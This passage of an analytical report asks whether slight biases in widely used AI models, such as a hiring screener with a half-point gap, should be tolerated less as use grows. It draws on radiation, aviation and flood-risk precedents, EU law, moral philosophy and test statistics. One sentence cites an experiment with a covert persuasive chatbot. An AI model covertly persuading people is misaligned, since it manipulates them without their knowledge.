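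A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed a criterion that does depend on the total. As TU Delft describes it, the committee argued that many locally acceptable risks can add up to a national risk that society rejects. It would limit each activity across the whole country:

expected deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

The standard deviation measures how much the annual death toll varies, so the formula gives higher values to activities that could kill many people at once. An activity with a 1% annual chance of killing one person and one with a 0.01% annual chance of killing 100 people both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the left side of the formula is about 0.3 for the first and 3.0 for the second.

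The policy factor β reflects how freely people take the risk and what they gain from it. The proposed values range from 0.01 for living near a factory to 100 for mountain climbing, with flooding at 0.1 and driving at 1.

If all 17 million people in the Netherlands used the faulty assistant, it would be expected to cause 1.7 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, their standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, about 1.3, so the left side is about 5.6. The assistant would pass if society judged it like flooding, which has a limit of 10, but not if society judged it like a factory, which has a limit of 1. With only 100,000 users, the left side would be about 0.3, and the assistant would pass both tests.

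The committee's method also divides the national allowance among individual sites:

C = (100 × β / (3 × √number of sites))²

With a β of 0.03 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the same value as in the Dutch criterion for chemical plants. If the number of sites doubles, the permitted frequency at each one halves. Each operator's limit therefore depends on how many such sites the country has.

Even this criterion counts only deaths. Because of the screening model's half-point bias, the disadvantaged group loses one pass in every 200 applications. That risk is far from negligible for each applicant, but losing an interview is much less serious than dying. Converting lost interviews into equivalent deaths would require weights that nobody has agreed on. HSE notes that no generally accepted weights exist even for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person.

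### Adding up small doses of radiation

Radiation protection has a measure designed for many small exposures, the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses that all members of a group receive. The rules of many countries follow advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) retains three principles. The first is that any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. The second is that, apart from medical treatment, no individual's dose from regulated sources should exceed a set limit. The third, optimization, is to keep the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.

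The ICRP also assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. It estimates the risk of cancer and inherited disease at about 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If a billion people each received a millionth of a sievert in a year, about as much as they get from natural sources in four hours, the collective dose would be 1,000 person-sieverts. At 5% per sievert, that implies about 50 cases of serious harm, mostly cancer.

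Yet the ICRP warns against this calculation. It says that adding up very low individual doses over long periods is inappropriate, and it advises against using trivial doses to calculate a number of cancer deaths. The collective dose is meant for comparing technologies and protective measures, mainly for workers. Before the ICRP published these recommendations, some members of an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency committee had called it problematic to add up very small doses over extremely large populations.

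The warning is in tension with the assumption that harm is proportional to dose, under which the 50 cases follow by multiplication. But studies of exposed people cannot detect the effect of such small doses, so the estimate depends on extrapolating in a straight line from much higher ones. If harm is not proportional to dose near zero, the true number could be much lower or higher than 50. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, objects that the ICRP is inconsistent because it says it knows too little about low doses to count the cancers they cause, but enough to call the doses trivial.

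The ICRP's warning applies strongly to the assistant that raises the risk of death by 1 in 10 million. That increase is too small to detect among deaths from other causes, so any estimate would have to come from a model of how bad advice leads to death, and the total of 100 deaths would be only as reliable as that model.

The warning applies less strongly to the screening model, because an audit with 15,700 pairs measures the half-point bias at the size it will have in use. The estimate of 50,000 lost passes therefore does not rely on extrapolating from larger effects.

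A total can be useful even when its absolute size is doubtful. ICRP (2021) continues to recommend the collective dose as a tool for optimization. Similarly, a developer could use estimated totals to choose between two versions of a model or decide which bias to fix first, as long as the same errors affect all the estimates.

The duty to keep reducing small radiation doses has come under political pressure. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a proposal to replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle while keeping the existing dose limits (*NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards*, 2026). The American Institute of Physics reports that the draft is still based on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. Fortune (2026) describes the replacement as a graded approach, with stricter measures as a worker's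 potential dose nears the limit. The Department of Energy has already abandoned the old principle. A system that grades precautions by each worker's dose would probably give less weight to a small dose that many people receive.

### Air traffic and the accident rate

Aviation offers a closer precedent for a product whose use is growing. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, led by Vice President Al Gore, proposed cutting US airlines' fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years in its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997). The rate was then 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures and had stayed low but roughly flat for two decades.

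The commission said to focus on the accident rate because traffic was growing, and the number of accidents would grow with it if the rate stayed the same. It cited a Boeing projection that, unless the global rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, estimated that at an unchanged rate the number of fatal US commercial accidents would grow from 6 to 9 a year by 2007.

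Those figures imply that traffic would grow by half, so holding accidents at 6 a year required cutting the accident rate by a third. The commission's goal of cutting the rate by 80% would have brought accidents below two a year. Traffic growth was therefore a reason to lower the rate, but it did not determine the size of the cut. The commission also relied on experts at the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, who were confident that an 80% reduction was achievable. Its reasoning is closer to the British duty to do what is practicable than to a fixed limit on deaths.

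Ten years later, fatal crashes had fallen by 65%, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). This was short of the goal but far more than was needed to offset growth in traffic. The target may not have caused the decline, since airlines and aircraft changed in many ways over the decade.

By the same arithmetic, if an assistant's use grows by a third, the developer has to reduce a bias by a quarter to keep the total effect constant. But aviation authorities could check their progress by counting crashes, which are hard to miss. A developer with a similar goal for a small bias would have to repeat a large audit for each new model.

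### Risk thresholds for AI

Researchers have proposed adapting such limits to advanced AI. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given level of harm may be, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model may be able to do without extra safeguards. For example, a risk threshold might bar a model from raising the probability of a cyberattack of a given severity by more than a set number of percentage points.

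Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk society should bear.

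Capability thresholds do little to catch a mild bias, because the bias doesn't depend on a model being able to do anything dangerous. A small, weak screening model can have the same half-point gap as the most advanced assistant. A risk threshold could in principle catch the bias if it limited total expected harm across all uses, but a threshold for a single catastrophe would miss it, as the FN curve does.

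*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman and colleagues, 2025) considers a broader range of risks, including discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But a threshold for intolerable risk corresponds to the top boundary of the British framework. Most small biases would fall below that boundary, where the harder question is how much effort a developer should make to reduce them.

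### Laws that depend on the number of users

Some European laws impose duties based on a product's reach. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered users. The act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market because of its reach.

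The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The models behind the leading assistants generally exceed the computing threshold, so the user criteria matter mostly for smaller models that become popular. The act's definition of systemic risk limits what these duties cover, because it concerns risks specific to the most capable models. A slight preference for one painkiller may fall outside that definition, even if it affects millions of people, because a much weaker model could share it.

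The EU's Digital Services Act has a higher threshold. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess systemic risks every year, including effects on fundamental rights, elections and public health, and take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

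OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. The duties do not begin until four months after the Commission formally designates a service. The act covers only platforms and search engines, so it applies more clearly to an assistant's web search than to a private conversation about a job application.

Neither law sets a maximum size for a bias. A company could find a half-point gap, record it in its risk assessment and argue that a costly correction would be disproportionate. The user thresholds only determine which companies have to look for such problems. Business software can also fall below them, since an employer's hiring tool may have a few hundred users but screen millions of applicants.

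US employment guidelines from 1978 came closer to setting a numerical limit. Under their "four-fifths rule", agencies generally regarded a hiring method as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate. The screening model's rates of 49.5% and 50.0% give a ratio of 99%, well above that threshold. The lower rate could fall to 40% and still meet the threshold, although that group would then receive a million fewer passes per 10 million of its applications than it would at the higher group's rate.

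The guidelines allowed smaller differences to count if they were both statistically and practically significant. With 10 million applications from each group, a half-point gap is about 22 standard errors, so it would clearly be statistically significant. The dispute would be over whether half a point matters in practice, and the guidelines gave no figure for that.

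## Whether tolerance should shrink as use grows

No regulator has set a maximum size for a slight bias, so developers have to choose their own rule. The simplest rules use four quantities: the benefit b of one use of the model, the harm h the bias does in one use, the number of uses V, and the one-time cost C of removing the bias.

### Releasing and repairing

If benefits and harms simply add up, releasing the model with its bias produces a net gain of V × (b − h). Volume changes the size of the gain but not its sign. If the model is worth a cent per use and the bias costs a hundredth of a cent per use, releasing the model beats withholding it whether it is used a thousand times or a trillion. A developer who asked only whether to release would therefore tolerate the same bias at any scale.

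Volume does matter for the decision to repair. Removing the bias prevents hV of harm and costs C, so the repair pays when hV is greater than C:

tolerated harm per use = C / V

Suppose a repair costs $1 million and the bias does $0.0001 of harm per use. The repair pays for itself after 10 billion uses, which is four days of ChatGPT's traffic at its mid-2025 rate. If the bias can act in only one of 1,000 prompts, that many relevant uses take about 11 years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then. V should therefore count only the relevant uses that remain before a new version removes the bias.

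Britain's duty to take reasonably practicable precautions is similar but gives extra weight to safety. If developers had to spend up to $10 to prevent $1 of harm, they would have to make the same repair after 1 billion uses.

Some repairs also have a running cost. A filter might slow every reply or block a few good ones. If this costs c per use, the tolerated harm is c + C/V, which never falls below c:

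| Remaining uses | Tolerated harm per use, $1 million repair | Same repair, plus $0.00002 per use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0.10 | $0.10002 |
| 1 billion | $0.001 | $0.00102 |
| 10 billion | $0.0001 | $0.00012 |
| 1 trillion | $0.000001 | $0.000021 |

A fixed cap on total harm, T, also makes tolerance inversely proportional to volume, V, since harm per use can be at most T/V. But a cap doesn't account for benefits or the cost of repair, so it can require a repair that costs far more than the harm it prevents.

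Caps on individual products can also penalize the safer product. Suppose two assistants each answer 500 million health questions a year. One gives two dangerous answers per million and the other gives one, so together they give 1,500 a year. If everyone switches to the safer assistant, the combined total falls to 1,000, but the safer assistant's total doubles from 500 to 1,000. A cap of 600 per product would forbid this improvement. A company could also get around such a cap by splitting one product into two. A single cap for all assistants, like the national allowance proposed for Dutch hazards, avoids both problems, but someone has to divide it among competitors.

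### When harm is not proportional to use

Harm can grow faster than use. An applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but has little hope if the other employers use the same model. Suppose total harm grows with the square of volume, from $1 million at 1 billion uses to $100 million at 10 billion, while each use brings a benefit of one cent. Total benefits then grow from $10 million to $100 million, so the model breaks even at 10 billion uses and does more harm than good beyond that. In this case even the decision to release depends on volume, and each tenfold increase in use makes the tolerated bias 100 times smaller.

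Other harms grow more slowly than use. A person who has already adopted an opinion can't be persuaded of it again, and the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of becoming more persuasive with repetition. For harms like these, tolerance should fall more slowly than C/V.

In elections, too, expected harm is roughly proportional to volume, as long as the shift in votes is small compared with the uncertainty about the margin. A few votes change the result only if it is extremely close, but nobody knows the margin in advance, so each added vote has a small chance of being decisive. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is then twice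 the average benefit per person, so voting is worthwhile if that candidate's victory would bring the average American a benefit greater than half the burden of voting. At the same odds per vote, a bias that adds 1,000 votes for one candidate in such a state has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result, and 10,000 votes have ten times that chance.

### What the biased model is compared with

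A popular model can do more good in total, which is a sound reason to release it despite more total harm. But this doesn't justify leaving the bias in place, because users get the benefit with or without the repair.

Benefits do affect the decision if the repair delays the release. Suppose people will use a model for L days and the repair would delay its release by d days. Repairing first is better than releasing the model and never repairing it when

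h > b × d/L + C/V

With a delay of nine days and a life of 180 days, the first term is 5% of the benefit however large V becomes, because each day of delay forgoes more benefit when there are more users. But if the benefit is greater than the harm, the developer can do better than either option by releasing the model and repairing it while people use it. b is only the model's advantage over whatever people would use in the meantime, so if that is the previous version, a short delay may lose very little benefit.

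The person or model being replaced may also be more biased than the new one, as in the earlier example of recruiters with a two-point bias. Over 10 million applications, the disadvantaged group would lose 50,000 passes with the screening model and 200,000 with the recruiters. A cap of 1,000 lost passes would rule out the model and leave the recruiters in place. Any cap should therefore apply to harm relative to the alternative.

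Still, this comparison supports using the model but not keeping its half-point bias, since a repaired model would save the other 50,000 passes as well. Recruiters also differ from one another, so an applicant who meets a biased one may meet a fairer one next time. The comparison also becomes outdated once employers have switched to software, because the alternative to a new model is then last year's model rather than a recruiter.

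### Whether anyone has a serious complaint

Some philosophers reject adding up small harms to different people. In the best-known version of this view, T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that only the reasons of individuals count as grounds for rejecting one. In his best-known example, a worker at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free the worker only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the worker's.

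On this view, a million weak complaints don't add up to a strong one. An applicant whose chance of passing falls from 50.0% to 49.5% has a weak complaint, and someone who gets slightly worse summaries has hardly any complaint.

But nobody has a serious complaint against the repair either. Divided among a billion users, a $1 million repair costs each of them a tenth of a cent. Someone who uses the assistant 1,000 times a year, at $0.0001 of harm per use, loses ten cents a year, which is 100 times their share of the repair cost. As the number of users grows, the harm to each stays the same while each user's share of the cost shrinks, so tolerance should fall even if harms are not added across people. The argument against aggregation is stronger when a repair seriously harms a few people, for instance by making the model useless for those with a rare disease.

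Biases that change decisions raise another difficulty for this view. Before anyone applies, each applicant faces only a small extra risk. Afterwards, 50,000 people have lost a pass, and some of them have lost a job. Nobody can identify these people, but their losses are not trivial. Parfit sets such cases apart as uncontroversial, using the example of a radiation dose that causes cancer many years later. The victim notices the cancer but may never learn its cause. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk beforehand or by the loss afterwards.

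The hard cases are effects too slight for anyone to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded, intensely thirsty men in a desert and a thousand helpers with a pint of water each. The helpers pour their pints into a cart, and the men share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If imperceptible effects had no moral weight, no helper would have a reason to contribute after the first hundred had, yet the remaining 900 pints together greatly relieve the men's thirst.

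Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody notices. One possible objection is that an improvement nobody notices is not an improvement. Parfit answers with a chain of comparisons. If a man can't notice the 101st pint, then on this view his thirst is as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint of water would then relieve his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint would, which is absurd. So either pain can change without the person noticing, or "at least as bad as" does not carry over from one step of a chain to the next. Parfit prefers the first answer, but argues that his conclusion holds either way.

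How well this applies to a developer depends on how the effects combine. In one of Parfit's examples, a torturer turns a switch a thousand times, each time raising one victim's pain imperceptibly, until the pain is severe. A model that nudges the same user every day is similar. In another example, a thousand torturers each imperceptibly raise the pain of the same thousand victims, so every victim ends up in severe pain. Several companies whose models share a bias could do harm in this way.

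A company whose bias reaches each person only once, and combines with nothing else, is closer to a third example, in which one torturer works alone and raises each victim's pain by a single step. Parfit is inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but accepts that many people disagree and that their view is not implausible. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but calls all three of his main arguments for this view highly questionable. The case for adding up effects is therefore weakest for a bias that nobody would notice even in total, and much stronger for one that changes decisions or builds up in the same person.

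Parfit also suggests why people look for someone with a complaint. In a small community, people could do great harm only by noticeably affecting particular people, who would resent it. But he notes that one person's actions can now have small effects on millions. Developers who wait for complaints before investigating a bias can therefore miss harm that is large in total but too small for any one person to notice.

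### Risks small enough to ignore

People have to ignore tiny risks every day because nobody has time to consider them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes also solves several hard theoretical problems, including one for theories with absolute duties. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, and even the smallest chance of doing so counts, then it is wrong to drive to work.

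This may justify a user in ignoring a 1 in a million chance of a dangerous answer. It gives the developer little justification, because the developer's decision covers every conversation. Over 500 million conversations, the same chance produces an expected 500 dangerous answers, and at least one is practically certain.

Parfit makes this point with the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any component failure with a daily chance of 1 in a million or less. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components with a 1-in-a-million daily chance of failing, a failure that could cause a catastrophe would happen about every ten days. Parfit concludes that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it could affect very many people or when they take it very many times.

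A related view is that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a grave one, so no quantity of slightly worse summaries is as bad as one death. Many people find this obvious, but Barrington argues that, given modest further assumptions, views of this kind conflict with another attractive principle, that we may compare two outcomes while ignoring anyone whose life is the same in both. Someone who keeps the first view may have to accept that the right decision about a bias can depend on the welfare of people the bias does not affect.

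### A bias against one group

Adding up everyone's benefits and harms can also hide an injustice. The disadvantaged group loses 4,000 offers because of the screening model, and most of those offers go to other applicants. If every offer counts equally, the net harm is close to zero, and no volume of use would justify a repair.

To avoid this, the developer can count the disadvantaged group's losses without subtracting other people's gains. If a lost offer counts as $1,000 of harm, the group loses $4 million over 10 million applications, and a $1 million repair pays for itself after 2.5 million applications.

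Benefits are easier to count in a model's favor when they go to the people its bias harms. Faster decisions might make up for a slight bias against applicants who also wait less, but it is hard to see why those applicants should accept a lower chance of a job because screening is cheaper for employers. A developer can therefore check whether b exceeds h within each group. If 90% of users gain one cent per use and 10% lose five cents, the average is a gain of 0.4 cents, but the model fails the check for the 10%.

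Fairness does not by itself require a stricter limit at higher volume. A half-point gap is as unfair to each applicant when 1,000 people apply as when 10 million do, so a limit on unfairness can reasonably be a fixed rate. Higher volume increases the number of people treated unfairly, which makes fixing the gap more urgent even when it is within the limit.

Limits on gaps also need a safeguard. A developer could close a gap in the quality of medical advice by giving worse answers to the group that had been getting better ones, which would increase the total harm.

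### Weighting by severity alone

One published metric takes account of how serious a bias is but not of how often it can act. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, scored eight language models for fairness on 12 datasets from nine areas of use. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3, because a biased decision there can do irreversible damage. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. The score is a weighted average:

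HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here s is the model's fairness on one dataset, from 0 to 1, and w is that dataset's weight. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights involve judgment and that users may need to adjust them. For instance, translation would belong in the top category if the texts were medical.

The researchers report that weighting changes the ranking of models substantially, but their figures don't support this. They give Claude 4 an unweighted score of 76.3, but the plain average of its 12 published scores is 60.9, almost the same as its weighted score of 60.7. Recalculating the unweighted scores for all eight models shows that weighting swaps only two pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

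Leaving out volume doesn't affect the comparison when an employer compares models for a single job, since each model would handle the same number of applications. It matters when a developer decides which bias to repair first. Suppose a chatbot's bias does a third as much harm per use as a hiring tool's, but people use the chatbot 1,000 times as often. The chatbot's bias does about 333 times as much total harm but gets a third of the weight. Multiplying each weight by the expected number of uses would correct this.

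### What developers have said about scale

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a few "red lines" that apply to all its products, among them a promise not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". OpenAI also notes that any system with hundreds of millions of users carries risks, and that changes to a model's behavior can't remove all of them.

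On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a revised version of the document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organized around five values, one of which is minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found the red lines unchanged.

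The red line on scaled exclusion concerns what people use a model for. An employer who unknowingly screens millions of applicants with a slightly biased model excludes people at scale, but isn't using the model for that purpose. The language about foreseeable consequences fits a small bias better, because a developer who has measured the bias can foresee its total effect. But a model deciding on one application has no information about the other 10 million decisions, so only someone who compares many outputs can apply the principle to a half-point shift. Neither passage specifies how large a shift is too large.

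Anthropic describes its constitution for Claude as the final authority on how it wants the model to be and to behave. When it announced the document, the company argued that publishing it lets people tell which of Claude's behaviors are intended, and that this kind of transparency will become more important as AIs gain influence in society. Once someone has measured a bias, a published standard helps show whether it was intended, but the standard does not help anyone detect the bias.

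### Caps that a test can't check

A cap is useful only if a developer can check whether a model complies with it. If a cap allows 1,000 bad outcomes in total, the permitted rate falls as use grows, and the developer needs a larger test.

For a rare failure, the rule of three gives the number of prompts that must pass without a failure. With a permitted rate of T/V, this is 3V/T, so the test grows in proportion to volume. If the cap T is 1,000, the test has to be 0.3% as large as the deployment. In practice it should be larger, because a model that fails at half the permitted rate would still produce at least one failure in a test of that size 78% of the time.

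For a small shift, the number of pairs depends on the square of the bias, so the test grows with the square of volume:

number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × discordant share × V² / T²

The table shows both requirements for a cap of 1,000, with 5% of pairs discordant:

| Deployment volume | Permitted rate, in percentage points | Clean prompts, rare failure | Pairs, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 300 | 3,900 |
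| 1 million | 0.1 | 3,000 | 392,000 |
| 2.5 million | 0.04 | 7,500 | 2.5 million |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 30,000 | 39 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0001 | 3 million | 390 billion |

At about 2.5 million decisions, the test needs as many pairs as there are decisions. Beyond that volume, the developer could test every real application in a pair and still not reliably detect a bias that changes a net 1,000 decisions. If 5% of 2.5 million pairs are discordant, those 125,000 pairs would split like coin tosses under an unbiased model, and the difference between the two sides would have a standard deviation of about 354. Reliable detection requires a difference of 2.8 standard deviations, or about 990 decisions. With separate groups instead of pairs, and pass rates near one half, the limit is only about 250,000 applications per group.

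If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a developer who tested every decision would know exactly how many had changed in each direction. But the developer could not tell from the count whether the difference came from a systematic bias or from the mix of applicants. Even an unbiased model can exceed the cap by chance. Over 10 million decisions with 5% discordant pairs, the net difference would exceed 1,000 in one direction or the other about 16% of the time. Over 100 million decisions, this would happen about 65% of the time. At that volume, a regulator who enforced the cap by counting would mostly penalize developers for differences that arose by chance.

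The developer can also invent extra applications. At a tenth of a cent per decision, testing 39 million pairs would cost about $78,500, which a large company could easily afford. For a model that will make a billion decisions in deployment, the test would cost about $785 million. Long before spending that much, the developer would run out of realistic applications that differ enough to count as independent evidence.

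Reducing the discordance helps more. The largest volume at which a cap can be checked is T² / (7.85 × discordant share), so lowering the share from 5% to 0.5% raises the limit from 2.5 million decisions to 25 million. If much of the discordance comes from random word choice, developers can reduce it by reading the model's answer probabilities directly or averaging many answers.

The rule that compares harm with the cost of repair also has to account for the cost of searching. Suppose each altered decision does $10 of harm. Over 10 million decisions, a bias of 0.02 percentage points does about $20,000 of harm and costs about $20,000 to find. Over 10 billion decisions, a bias of 0.002 points does about $2 million of harm and costs about $2 million to find. When volume grows a thousandfold, the smallest bias worth searching for therefore shrinks only tenfold, while the smallest known bias worth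 repairing shrinks a thousandfold. If only one suspected bias in ten is real, a bias must be about twice as large to be worth searching for.

Absolute caps therefore suit rare, recognizable failures if the grader is good enough, but not small shifts at high volume, where no practical test can show whether a model complies. For such shifts, a regulator could instead set a permitted rate and require the developer to show that the bias is below it. If the limit were 0.1 percentage points against a particular group, an unbiased model would have about an 80% chance of passing a test with 392,000 pairs. A model with a true bias of 0.05 points would need about four times as many pairs for the same chance, so developers would have a reason to reduce biases well below the limit.

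Engineers can meet some caps by design instead of by testing. If software removes applicants' names before applications reach the model, the names cannot change any decisions, and engineers don't have to test for a difference of a ten-thousandth of a point. They have to check that the software removes every name, which is much easier. They still have to test for biases that depend on schools, addresses or writing style.
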